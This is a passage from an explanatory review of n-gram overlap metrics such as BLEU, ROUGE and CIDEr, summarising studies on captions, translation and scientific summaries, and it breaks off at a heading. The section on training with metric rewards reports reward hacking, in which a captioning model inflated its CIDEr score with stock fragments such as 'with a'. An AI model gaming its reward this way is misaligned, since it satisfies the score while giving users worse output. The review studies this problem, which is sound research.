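Caglayan and colleagues tested this on datasets with several human references per item. They scored each set of references against the remaining sets, then scored a system's output against those same sets. On COCO photos, the system's captions scored higher than the human ones on all four metrics (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr), with a BLEU of 30.3 against 19.5 and a CIDEr of 1.05 against 0.88. On 1,357 Chinese sentences translated into English, Google Translate beat human translators on BLEU, 41.8 to 38.2, and tied with them on ROUGE-L, but the humans scored slightly higher on METEOR and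 CIDEr. Humans also scored slightly higher on those two metrics for English video captions, while the system scored higher on every metric for Chinese video captions.

The same team tested how much individual words affect the scores by treating one set of human COCO captions as a system's output and replacing selected words with a placeholder. Replacing every "a", which accounts for 16.7% of the words, cut BLEU from 19.95 to 9.20 and ROUGE-L from 47.4 to 34.8. Replacing the same proportion of words, chosen at random from the content words, cut BLEU only to 13.63 and ROUGE-L to 41.7, although it removes far more of a caption's meaning. METEOR and CIDEr each fell by about the same amount in both tests.

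Rare words had little effect on BLEU. Replacing every word that appeared fewer than 30 times in the training data affected 1.44% of the words and lowered BLEU from 19.96 to 19.80. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by 0.33 points. A developer could easily mistake either difference for noise, so a system that learned to get every rare word right would score only slightly higher.

These results come from captions, translations and dialogue, not scientific text. In scientific text, rare words probably make up a larger share of the total, and losing them would lower the score more. They also more often identify the paper.

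### Decoding by expected score

Some systems apply the expected-score formula directly. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system samples a pool of outputs from a language model, scores each one against the others with a metric, and returns the one with the highest average score. The samples stand in for the unknown references. Likely sentences appear in the pool more often, so they count for more in the average, as the weights p(r) require.

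Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the method on translation, usually with pools of 100 samples. They mainly used chrF, which counts matching character sequences, but also tried BLEU and METEOR. The chosen translations overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than with beam search, the usual method, which looks for the single most probable output. They attribute the bias in the chosen translations to the metrics' reliance on surface similarity. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that contains it agrees with few of the others. Plain random sampling got the word frequencies right but produced the worst translations.

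The outputs also reflected other biases of the metric, such as a preference for shorter or longer text. For translations from Danish to Esperanto, the references averaged 11.9 tokens (words or pieces of words). A version of chrF that favors precision led to translations averaging 10.6 tokens, and one that favors recall led to an average of 12.5.

Choosing the consensus has benefits. Müller and Sennrich added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When copies made up around 10% of the examples, beam search returned a copy about half the time, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so less than 10% of the time. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also reduced hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. It discards a copied sentence because the copy is an outlier in the pool, but a correct, unusual detail is also an outlier unless the model gives it enough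 probability to appear in most samples.

In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce the consensus output directly. A model writes a group of outputs for the same input, and training makes the ones that agree most with the rest more likely. The training used no human references and measured agreement with BLEURT, a learned metric that doesn't count n-grams. It still raised ROUGE-L on one-sentence news summaries from 0.362 to 0.410 for a Llama model and from 0.231 to 0.247 for a Mistral model. Moving toward a model's own consensus can therefore raise overlap with human text, but ROUGE doesn't measure whether the summaries also became more generic. Ichihara and colleagues warn that training may pass flaws in the agreement metric on to the model.

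### Training on the metric

Developers can also use an overlap metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its high-scoring outputs more likely. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that became standard for captions. The model writes two captions for a photo, one by random sampling and one by the method it will use in practice. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the other caption, and less likely if it scores lower.

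They trained the same captioning model on each metric in turn:

| Score on | No reward (human captions only) | CIDEr as reward | BLEU as reward | ROUGE-L as reward | METEOR as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | **106.3** | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 | 31.9 | **33.2** | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | **55.4** | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | **25.9** |

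The model trained on a given metric scores highest on that metric. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores, while training on CIDEr raised all four. Most later work on captions has used CIDEr as the reward.

Even CIDEr rewarded stock phrases at first. Rennie and colleagues report that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains in score, despite the metric's safeguards against this. The problem disappeared when they counted the end of the sentence as a word, so that an unfinished caption missed a match. Gaining score from such fragments is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward in ways its developers didn't want. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) traces early cases in text generation to overlap metrics.

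Finished sentences can be generic too. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) show four different photos for which a model trained with a CIDEr reward wrote the same caption. They compared three models with and without the reward on 5,000 test photos. The best model scored 127.7 on CIDEr with the reward and 112.2 without it, but it used only 753 distinct words with the reward, against 935 without. A separate program then tried to match each caption to its photo. It ranked the right photo first for 26.6% of the best model's captions with the reward and 26.5% without, so a gain of 15 points in CIDEr came with almost no improvement in telling photos apart. For the weakest model, the rate was lower with the reward, at 16.3% against 19.0%.

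CIDEr training narrows a model's vocabulary even though CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the training method. A model that has learned from human captions already favors common words, so it seldom samples rare ones, and training can't reward a word that the model never samples. *Compare and Reweight* (2020) suggests that giving equal weight to each photo's several references also contributes, because it encourages words that all of them share.

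Weighting words by rarity reduces the advantage of generic words but does not remove it. Suppose the credit for matching a word is the logarithm of the number of texts divided by the number that contain it, which is the usual weight for rarity. In the example with 20 references, a match is worth ln(20/1), or 3.00, for the treatment and ln(20/12), or 0.51, for "patients". Multiplied by the chances of matching, these give expected credits of 0.15 and 0.31, so "patients" is still ahead, but by a factor of two instead of twelve. The system also needs to be only about 10% sure of the treatment before naming it gives the higher expected score, compared with 60% when all words count equally. This calculation simplifies CIDEr, which also adjusts for the rest of the sentence, but it is consistent with the pattern that CIDEr favors generic text less than the other metrics do and still favors it somewhat.

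Honda and colleagues then reversed some of the damage by briefly retraining the model's final layer on human captions, with extra weight on words it had rarely used. The best model's vocabulary grew from 753 to 1,776 words, and the search program ranked the right photo first for 32.5% of captions. Its CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1. Human raters, who compared captions for 50 photos, found the new ones more distinctive (3.34, against a fixed score of 3 for the old model) and just as correct and fluent. A developer who relied on CIDEr would have rejected the better model. Human captions scored even lower on the same test, with a CIDEr of 88.4.

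Researchers still train models on these metrics. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, Liang (2025) raised CIDEr from 84.3 to 97.6 with Rennie and colleagues' method and to 100.0 with a newer method that compares five samples at a time. The score on SPICE, which compares the objects and relationships that captions mention, stayed at 16.4 with the older method and rose to 17.1 with the newer one. Liang argues that more samples should also produce more varied captions, but reports no measure of variety.

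Others combine CIDEr with a second reward. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a program that scores how well a caption fits its photo. Training on that score alone produced strings of repeated keywords with broken grammar, and CIDEr dropped to 47.2. Training on CIDEr alone produced fluent captions with a CIDEr of 114.5 but a weaker fit to the photos, which Li and colleagues connect to the tendency of n-gram metrics to favor "safe, template-like phrases". Mixing the two rewards equally added information about the photo that word overlap does not measure, and it gave both a better fit than training on CIDEr alone and a higher CIDEr of 118.7.

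The choice of overlap metric is not settled either. *READ More than What You See* (2026) compares CIDEr and ROUGE as training rewards for generating spoken descriptions of film scenes for blind audiences. Training with CIDEr gave slightly higher CIDEr scores. But when training also rewarded coherence with the surrounding descriptions, ROUGE did better on measures designed for the task, perhaps because it penalizes rewording less.

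### Large test sets and several references

A larger test set doesn't remove the advantage of stock phrases, because that advantage is a bias and a larger sample reduces only random error. Even with a large test set, BLEU placed a captioning model above people, and CIDEr placed the repetitive model above the one that raters preferred. A defender of these metrics could reply that developers meant them to rank systems over a whole test set, with several references for each item, and that tricks with single sentences miss the point. The constant-output results partly support this, since the fixed sentence never beat the strongest system on any metric in Caglayan and colleagues' comparison. But rankings lower down were less reliable, as the Japanese and dialogue results show.

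Additional references are a better answer. Chen and colleagues, who run the COCO caption server, describe a simple model of how people choose words. If an object is in a photo, each person mentions it with a certain word with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody uses the word if the object is absent. "Elephant" has a high p and "bright" a low one. With k references, the chance that at least one contains the word is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is what that gives for a correct but uncommon word that one writer in five would use, and for a stock word that three in five would use:

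| References | Correct but uncommon word (p = 0.2) | Stock word (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one reference, the stock word is three times as likely to match as a correct but less common word, but this advantage is gone with 40 references. A word for something that isn't in the photo never matches, so a metric with many references can distinguish a correct but uncommon word from a wrong one, which it can't do reliably with one reference.

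Real scores change in the way the model predicts. Chen and colleagues collected 40 references for 5,000 of their test photos, because many metrics agree better with human judgment when they have more references. The extra human caption for each photo scores higher against the 40 references on every metric, not only on BLEU:

| Metric | 5 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.217 | 0.471 |
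| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr | 0.854 | 0.910 |

BLEU more than doubles because it counts a match with any reference. CIDEr rises by only 7%, probably because it averages over the references, so an unusual word that appears in just one of them adds little to the score.

More references also help a generic sentence, because its stock words become almost certain to match. The highest constant-output scores in Caglayan and colleagues' study came from the MSVD videos, which have up to 41 references each, though MSVD also differs from the other datasets in other ways, so the number of references may not be the main reason. Still, extra references mostly correct the unfairly low scores of accurate paraphrases and do less to reduce the credit that false sentences get for stock phrases.

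Scientific tasks usually have one reference, which puts them in the top row of the first table. Chen and colleagues also told their caption writers not to begin with "There is", which removed one stock opening from the references, but nobody gives scientists a similar instruction. A frequently cited paper has many citation sentences, but researchers wrote them for different purposes, so they can't replace 40 descriptions of the same photo.

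## What studies of generated scientific text found

Scientific writing contains more stock phrases for an overlap metric to reward than news or casual writing does. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, measured how often summaries in the same collection share wording. They counted a summary as repetitive if it shared at least four consecutive words with another summary. By that standard, 99% of the human-written abstracts of scientific papers were repetitive, compared with 88% of the human-written conclusions of medical reviews, 60% to 69% of the summaries in two news collections, and 27% of the summaries of Reddit posts. Length accounts for some of the gap, since a longer summary has more chances to share a phrase.

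Models trained on scientific text overuse its phrases. Salkar and colleagues trained a model on scientific papers and then had it summarize news articles. It wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 summaries, including one about the killer of a schoolgirl. The full phrase occurs in only 2 of the 203,037 training papers, though parts of it are more common. "However, there is insufficient evidence to" appeared in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries, including one about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of how quarks interact. Across 731,406 summaries, repetition rose most when the training data was medical conclusions, followed by scientific papers. Salkar and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on stock phrases from its training data when it is uncertain what to write. A system designed to get a high expected score should do the same when uncertain.

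Researchers have to compare metric scores with expert judgments of the same text to tell whether the repeated phrases get undeserved credit, because repetition alone doesn't show this.

### Sentences that explain a citation

In *Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents*, Luu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 610,000 sentences in which one computer science paper cites another. The model then had to write the citation sentence for a new pair of papers.

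They compared it with a retrieval system that writes nothing itself. For each new pair of papers, the system finds a similar pair in the training data and returns the sentence that human authors wrote about that pair. Its output is therefore fluent and conventional but describes other papers, much like Candidate 1.

The judges were 37 researchers in language processing, most of them graduate students. They gave over 800 yes-or-no judgments on whether a sentence was correct and whether it described a specific relationship between the two papers. BLEU and ROUGE-L are on a scale of 0 to 100.

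| Measure | Generator | Retrieval system | Published sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, whole test set | 9.92 | 10.23 | – |
| ROUGE-L, whole test set | 8.7 | 9.8 | – |
| BLEU, subset used for the human evaluation | 11.22 | 10.29 | – |
| Specific, according to the judges | 72.3% | 74.8% | 81.4% |
| Correct, according to the judges | 64.0% | 46.3% | 72.1% |
| Both specific and correct | 55.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |

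On the whole test set, the retrieval system has higher BLEU and ROUGE-L than the generator, but the judges found its sentences correct far less often. This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems, because the judges saw only papers from their own field, and on that subset BLEU also favors the generator. Luu and colleagues had also tuned the retrieval system to raise its BLEU score, which was tied with the generator's at 9.93 before tuning. The gaps are also tiny. A difference of 1.1 points in ROUGE-L is roughly one more matching word in every ninety. The study shows that overlap metrics barely distinguish a system that is right 64% of the time from one that is right 46% of the time, but it doesn't show that they prefer false sentences.

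Another version of the retrieval system ignored the citing paper and searched only for papers similar to the cited one. It had no way to determine which relationship to describe, yet its BLEU was 9.79, only 0.14 below that of the untuned version that used both papers. Its ROUGE-L of 9.6 was also higher than the generator's.

The human judgments also have problems, because the judges read only the abstracts. Luu and colleagues tested the judges by showing them published citation sentences next to the wrong papers. When one of the two papers was wrong, the judges still accepted the sentence 46% to 47% of the time, and when both were wrong, 18% of the time. The retrieval system's 46.3% is therefore about the score a sentence gets for being on the right topic. Two of the researchers then checked 50 of the generator's sentences against the full papers and found 11 correct, 7 too vague and 32 wrong.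 The vague ones, such as "This work is an extension of the paper," could fit almost any follow-up paper.

The judges rated retrieved sentences about as specific as generated ones, so vagueness doesn't explain the retrieval system's scores. Its sentences were specific but wrong, and the metrics didn't distinguish wrong text from correct text. This is a broader problem than a preference for generic text.

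The generator's sentences often lacked the names of models and datasets, so Luu and colleagues changed its input. They replaced the cited paper's abstract with a list of its 100 most distinctive terms, had the generator write 20 sentences, and kept the one that best covered the paper's key entities. BLEU rose from 9.92 to 13.50 and ROUGE-L from 8.7 to 12.3. In a second check of 50 sentences, 13 were correct, up from 11 in the first check, 6 were too vague and 31 were wrong. The increase in correct sentences could easily be chance, but the gain in BLEU was larger than any gap between the original systems.

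This result complicates the argument that stock phrases raise scores, because the scores rose after the generator received more content terms. Unigram matches reward the right terms, but a sentence can contain all of them and still misstate how they relate. For example, "melatonin delays sleep onset in adolescents" would be wrong if the trial found the opposite.

Two further experiments show how much a citation sentence's score depends on wording. When Luu and colleagues chose the best of 20 generated sentences by BLEU against the reference, the overall score reached 19.50, about twice the usual score, although the generator had the same information about the papers. When they instead gave the generator the first three words of the published sentence, the BLEU score of the remaining words rose to 21.38. Those three words largely determine the sentence's structure but seldom reveal much about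 a paper's content.

### Conclusions of medical reviews

Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each of which ends with the reviewers' conclusions. In 2022, the organizers of a shared task on Multi-document Summarization for Literature Review (MSLR) invited teams to build systems that write a review's conclusion from the abstracts of its trials. They ranked entries by ROUGE, BERTScore and a measure of whether the generated conclusion reports the same direction of effect as the reviewers' conclusion.

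Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, collected expert judgments on six systems from the Cochrane half of the task. Two annotators with biomedical training answered eight questions about each of 597 summaries:

- whether the summary was fluent
- whether its population, its intervention (the treatment) and its outcome agreed with the reference (three questions)
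- which direction of effect the summary and the reference each reported (two questions)
- how strong a claim each of them made (two questions)

Separately, five raters compared pairs of summaries 452 times and chose the one in each pair that better reflected the reference. In the table, 1 is the best rank. The last column gives the share of each system's summaries that contain its most repeated eight-word phrase.

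| System | ROUGE | Human preference | Population, intervention and outcome, by annotators | PIO-Overlap | Direction of effect, by annotators | Most repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 65.1% |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 55.5% |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 22.8% |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9.4% |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 18.7% |
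| BART (baseline) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 59.1% |

The system ranked fifth by ROUGE came first in human preference, and SciSpace, ranked second by ROUGE, came last. SciSpace had the highest ROUGE score of the six on the task's own leaderboard, which used ROUGE-L and the full test set. But the system ranked first in the ROUGE column came second with the raters, and two others have the same rank in both columns. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.03, so the rankings are unrelated rather than reversed.

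Six systems are too few to establish much. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The raters' own ranking is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters' choices, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original.

The correlations for individual summaries are firmer evidence because they rest on hundreds of texts. ROUGE's correlation with the annotators' scores was −0.014 for fluency, −0.010 for population, intervention and outcome, 0.007 for direction of effect and −0.035 for strength of claim. All four are indistinguishable from zero, so a summary's ROUGE score did not help predict whether it named the right treatment.

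### Counting populations, interventions and outcomes

Wang and colleagues also tested PIO-Overlap, a metric designed to ignore stock phrases. It uses a trained program to find the phrases in each text that name a population, an intervention or an outcome. The score is the share of these phrases in the reference that have a match in the candidate. Two phrases match if they have the same label and one contains the other, so "adolescents" matches "healthy adolescents".

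Reference A has three such phrases: "melatonin", "sleep onset" and "adolescents". Candidate 1, the false sentence, has "exercise", "blood pressure" and "adults" instead, so it scores 0. Candidate 2 matches "melatonin" and "adolescents" and scores 2/3. This reverses the ranking from BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, although Candidate 2 still gets no credit for paraphrasing "sleep onset" as "fall asleep sooner".

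On the real summaries, PIO-Overlap had a correlation of 0.358 with the annotators' scores for population, intervention and outcome, while none of the other six metrics exceeded 0.142. PIO-Overlap also ranked the systems in almost the same order as those scores did. But its correlation with agreement on the direction of effect was only 0.033. A summary can have the right patients, drug and outcome and still report that an ineffective drug works.

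### A stock phrase that is also a finding

The most common phrase was the same for four of the six systems: "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". It appears in 65.1% of ITTC-2's summaries, while the most common sequence of that length in the human-written conclusions appears in 1.5% of them. Some seven-word sequences occur in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and Wang and colleagues found rates up to 500 times those in the training summaries. Up to 90% of the long repeated sequences also occur in the training summaries, but almost none occur in the trial abstracts the systems summarized.

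A statement that the trials don't settle the question reports a result, unlike "the study examined the effect of", which makes no claim about the findings. A system that writes this statement by default will misreport every review that reached a different conclusion.

The last two columns of the table fit that explanation. Of the six systems, the three that used their most frequent phrase in more than half of their summaries rank worst on direction of effect, and the more often they used it, the worse they rank. The rank correlation across all six is 0.94, which is significant even with so few systems. Wang and colleagues did not test this link, though, and a different phrase length might weaken it.

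It is much less clear that the phrase raised the systems' ROUGE scores. The two systems with the highest ROUGE repeated it in more than half of their summaries, but the baseline, which has the lowest ROUGE, was almost as repetitive. The whole phrase also can't match the references often, because no eight-word sequence appears in more than 1.5% of them, so any credit must come mostly from matches on fragments of the phrase.

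Matching fragments can give a wrong conclusion a higher ROUGE score than a correct one. Suppose the reviewers wrote "there is some evidence that melatonin helps adolescents to fall asleep". The candidate "there is insufficient evidence to support the use of melatonin in adolescents" matches six of the reference's eleven words ("there", "is", "evidence", "to", "melatonin" and "adolescents"), for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.55. The candidate "taking melatonin makes sleep come sooner in adolescents" gets the conclusion right but matches only two words, for a recall of 0.18. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much of each system's ROUGE score came from matches like "there is", so their study doesn't show how common such cases are.

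The other half of the shared task used *MS²* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021), a larger collection of 20,000 medical reviews from many publishers. DeYoung and colleagues compared 133 generated summaries with the references and found the same direction of effect in 67, about half. Of the 133 references, 82 reported a positive effect, so a constant-output baseline that always wrote that the treatment works would have agreed with 82, more than the trained model did.

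The model's errors also tended toward the common answer. When the reference conclusion was insufficient evidence, the model reported a positive effect in 19 of 39 cases. The Cochrane systems tended toward insufficient evidence instead. The difference probably reflects which conclusion was more common in each set of training reviews.

### What ROUGE's matches consist of

The most direct measurement of where ROUGE scores come from uses news summaries. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) took summaries in which experts had marked every phrase that expresses the same information as a phrase in the reference. For each word that ROUGE-1 matched between a summary and its reference, they checked whether the two occurrences were in phrases marked as expressing the same information.

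Deutsch and Roth found that, on average, 25% of the matches were between words that the two texts used to say the same thing. This figure is an upper limit, because when a word occurred several times, they paired the copies in whichever way gave the highest result.

They also sorted the matches by type of word. In the same collection, 54.6% of the matches were between function words, and 58.7% were between words in noun phrases. The categories overlap, since "the" in "the trampoline" belongs to both. Only 2.2% of the matches involved a verb together with its subject or object, the smallest unit that expresses who did what. In a second collection, of newspaper articles, the figures were 48.4% for function words and 6.7% for verbs with a subject or object.

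Candidate 1 looks fairly typical by these standards. Five of its eight matches with Reference A (62.5%) are function words, and none of the eight conveys information that the two sentences share.

The other three matches, "study", "examined" and "effect", show why the news figures may understate the problem for scientific text. Deutsch and Roth treat matching nouns as a sign that two summaries discuss the same topic. This usually works for news because the nouns name people, places and events. But "study" and "effect" would also count as topic matches, so a similar analysis of scientific text would need a separate category for them.

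Function words would do no harm in ROUGE if every summary matched about the same number of them, since they would then raise all scores equally. Results on news summaries partly support this. When Deutsch and Roth counted only words in noun phrases, which removed a large part of the matches, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 for individual summaries and from 0.80 to 0.79 for whole systems.

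The equal share of function words shrinks the differences between systems, though. Deutsch and Roth compared an older news summarizer with a much better one. The newer system's ROUGE-1 was only 7% higher, and its score on function words alone was 5% higher, even though its score on complete combinations of subject, verb and object rose by 22%, from 5.8 to 7.1.

This defense also depends on every system writing about the right subject. The news summarizers almost always did, but the retrieval system of Luu and colleagues often did not, and its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores did not reflect this.

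METEOR largely shares this problem. On the same news summaries, it correlated at 0.91 with ROUGE-1 but at only 0.63 with the experts' count of shared information, close to ROUGE-1's 0.59.

### Captions that editors like and metrics mark down

Overlap metrics also give low scores to good text that uses unexpected words. Hsu, Hsu and colleagues report the clearest case in scientific writing in *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?*, which appeared in 2026 but tests models from 2023 and 2024. The 2023 SciCap Challenge asked teams to build systems that write figure captions, and gave them 476,389 figures from papers in eight fields, most with their published captions for training. The organizers chose the winners by a version of ROUGE-2 that is adjusted for length because longer texts tend to score higher.

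After the challenge, Hsu and colleagues added GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that reads images and text, without training it on the captions. Three professional editors of technical papers then ranked six captions, including the paper's own, for each of 100 figures. The scores below are for computer science papers, and the last column gives the editors' overall ranking.

| Source of caption | Average length (tokens) | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2, adjusted for length | Editors' order |
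|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 28.0 | 0.017 | 0.324 | 1.70 | 1 |
| Authors of the paper | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Pegasus, a summarization model | 12.4 | 0.118 | 0.394 | 4.84 | 3 |
| NJUST, a winning team | 8.3 | 0.078 | 0.373 | 6.32 | 4 or 5 |
| USTC, a winning team | 10.9 | 0.048 | 0.314 | 3.38 | 4 or 5 |
| UniChart, a chart-reading model | 8.1 | 0.007 | 0.184 | 1.83 | 6 |

NJUST's system won by the official metric, which the team had trained it to optimize. Its computer science captions average eight tokens, while human captions in that field average about 25 words. The editors ranked it below Pegasus, which the organizers had included only as a baseline.

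Editors ranked GPT-4V's captions highest, although its adjusted ROUGE-2 was less than a third of NJUST's. Its ROUGE-1, however, was close to that of the two winning teams. GPT-4V used many of the same words as the authors but in different sequences, so it lost most of the credit for longer n-grams. The other models had trained on the challenge's captions and could learn how authors usually phrase them.

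Length doesn't explain the editors' preference. Hsu and colleagues asked GPT-4V for captions of about 25 words, the human average in computer science, and it still ranked first. They also tried limiting each caption to the length of the authors' version, but GPT-4V exceeded the limit on average (44.6 words against 39.7), so that test is less informative. Memorization doesn't explain the preference either, since the editors also preferred GPT-4V's captions for papers that appeared after its training data ended.

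The editors' comments suggest why good captions score badly. Of 1,123 comments, 25% mentioned whether a caption gave enough detail and 16% whether it stated the figure's main message. Many published captions do neither. If a system writes a similar caption but adds the main message, the caption is more useful, but each added word that is missing from the published version lowers its precision score.

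No reference-based metric could have matched the editors' ranking, because the author-written caption is the reference and automatically gets a perfect score, which a generated caption can at best equal. The challenge organizers had tried to reduce the effect of poor references by selecting 460 figures with good captions, but the systems scored similarly on that subset and the full test set.

The editors judged how much a caption would help a reader understand the figure, not whether it was accurate. They had backgrounds in literature, astrophysics and neuroscience, while the figures came from fields as different as economics and mathematics. They could have rated a fluent caption highly even if it described the wrong trend. The study is strong evidence that overlap scores don't track what editors like, but weaker evidence about whether they track accuracy.

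### Paragraphs by language models about a cited paper

*Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* examined content more closely. It had two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, write related-work paragraphs about a cited paper. The researchers listed the individual facts in 30 published paragraphs, and three annotators counted how many of these facts the models' paragraphs mentioned. On average, the models' paragraphs covered 35% to 49% of the facts, depending on the model and how much information it received.

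Across the 120 paragraphs, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.10 with fact coverage, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. BERTScore and BLEURT had higher but still weak correlations of 0.25 and 0.29. Two metrics that use a trained model to check whether one text follows from the other had correlations near zero, so moving away from n-grams did not by itself solve the problem.

The annotators also wrote paragraphs for the same 30 papers without seeing the published versions. On a scale of 0 to 100, these paragraphs scored 14.2 on ROUGE-L when the annotators had only the abstracts, and 16.3 when they also knew the purpose of the citation and had an example sentence. As with photo captions, competent writers working separately share little exact wording.

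One result in the same study favors ROUGE. Across 2,729 paragraphs, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had similar ROUGE scores, while one of the entailment metrics scored GPT-3.5 clearly higher. The annotators did not consistently prefer either model, though with only 30 papers they could have missed a real difference.

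## How CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases

CIDEr replaces METEOR's fixed list of function words with a weight for every word and phrase. Those that appear in fewer texts get a higher weight, so "the" has a weight of zero, "study" a low weight and "melatonin" a high one. On single words, this weighting scores the true sentence, Candidate 2, far above the false one, Candidate 1. But CIDEr also scores longer phrases, where the weighting helps much less.

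### Counting the texts that contain a phrase

The idea of giving rare terms more weight comes from library search. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, studied three collections of documents that people searched by keyword. In a collection of 200 documents, the stem "flow" occurred in 144, so searching for it barely narrowed the results. Deleting very frequent keywords made searches worse overall, because about half the terms in a typical request were frequent ones. Spärck Jones instead counted every match but gave more weight to matches on rare terms. In the 200-document collection, a term found in 90 documents had a weight of 2, and a term found in three had a weight of 7. This weighting improved the results in all three collections.

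The number of texts that contain a term is its *document frequency*. The usual weight today is *inverse document frequency*, or idf, which Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, writes as

idf = log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the term's document frequency. The base of the logarithm makes no real difference, and the calculations below use the natural logarithm. Here are some invented counts for a collection of 1,000 sentences:

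| Term | Sentences that contain it | idf |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0 |
| study | 368 | 1.0 |
| melatonin | 18 | 4.0 |
| any term that occurs in one sentence | 1 | 6.9 |

*Tf-idf* multiplies this weight by the term frequency (tf), the number of times the term occurs in a given text. If a sentence uses "melatonin" twice, the word's tf-idf is 8. The tf-idf of "the" stays at 0 however often it occurs.

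Idf depends on how often writers use a term, regardless of the term's meaning. As Spärck Jones pointed out, even a term with a precise meaning does little to distinguish documents if most of them contain it.

The same counting works for phrases, but it always gives even a stock phrase at least as much weight as its rarest word, and usually more. Every text that contains "the study examined the" also contains "examined", so the phrase can't have a higher document frequency than the word, or a lower idf.

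### Two earlier weighted metrics

CIDEr was not the first overlap metric to use such weights. In 2002, the US standards agency NIST released a modified version of BLEU, which researchers call the NIST score. Doddington (2002) describes it in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*. One reason for the weights was to "combat possible gaming" by systems that produce the likeliest n-grams. The weight of an n-gram is

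log₂(occurrences of the n-gram without its last word / occurrences of the whole n-gram)

This weight measures how hard the last word of a phrase is to predict from the words before it. If "the effect" occurs 100 times in the references and "the effect of" occurs 95 times, the longer phrase has a weight of only 0.07. The formula therefore gives stock phrases less weight than idf does. But it can also give a rare content phrase a weight of zero, as happens with "sleep onset" if "sleep" occurs only once in the references and is followed by "onset".

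Doddington tested the weights on six commercial Chinese-to-English translation systems. For single words, weighting raised the correlation with human ratings of how much meaning the translations kept from 97.7% to 99.0%. For three-word sequences, it lowered the correlation from 94.8% to 84.5%. Doddington suspected that the references contained too little text to estimate the frequency of longer phrases. Estimating the weights from a large news collection instead gave mixed results.

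Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, added tf-idf weights to BLEU's matches. In one of their examples, the systems Systran and Candide translated the same French sentence and matched equally many words of the human translation, so both had an unweighted recall of 0.65. Their matches differed in two words. Systran matched "heads" (weight 4.6) and "confrontation" (5.9), while Candide matched "case" (3.7) and "had" (0.6). Weighted recall was 0.53 for Systran and 0.42 for Candide.

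Human judges found Candide's translations fairly fluent but the least faithful to the source, and BLEU overrated them. Across the four systems with human ratings, BLEU had a correlation of 0.59 with faithfulness, while recall with tf-idf weights had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.87, depending on which human translation was used as the reference. With only four systems, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

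### How CIDEr calculates a score

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about the same image. The metric has five steps:

1. Reduce every word to its stem.
2. List the n-grams of one to four words in the candidate and in each reference.
3. Give each n-gram its tf-idf weight. The document frequency is the number of images with at least one reference that contains the n-gram.
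4. For each length of n-gram, compare the candidate with each reference by *cosine similarity*, and average the results over the references.
5. Average the four lengths, with equal weight for each.

Cosine similarity treats the weights of a sentence as a vector, which here is just a list with one number for each n-gram. The similarity of candidate c and reference r is

(c · r) / (‖c‖ × ‖r‖)

The numerator multiplies the two weights of each n-gram that both sentences contain and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Two identical sentences score 1, and two sentences that share no n-gram with a positive weight score 0. An n-gram that only one sentence contains lengthens that sentence's vector and lowers the score, which is how CIDEr combines precision and recall.

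### The example sentences with weights

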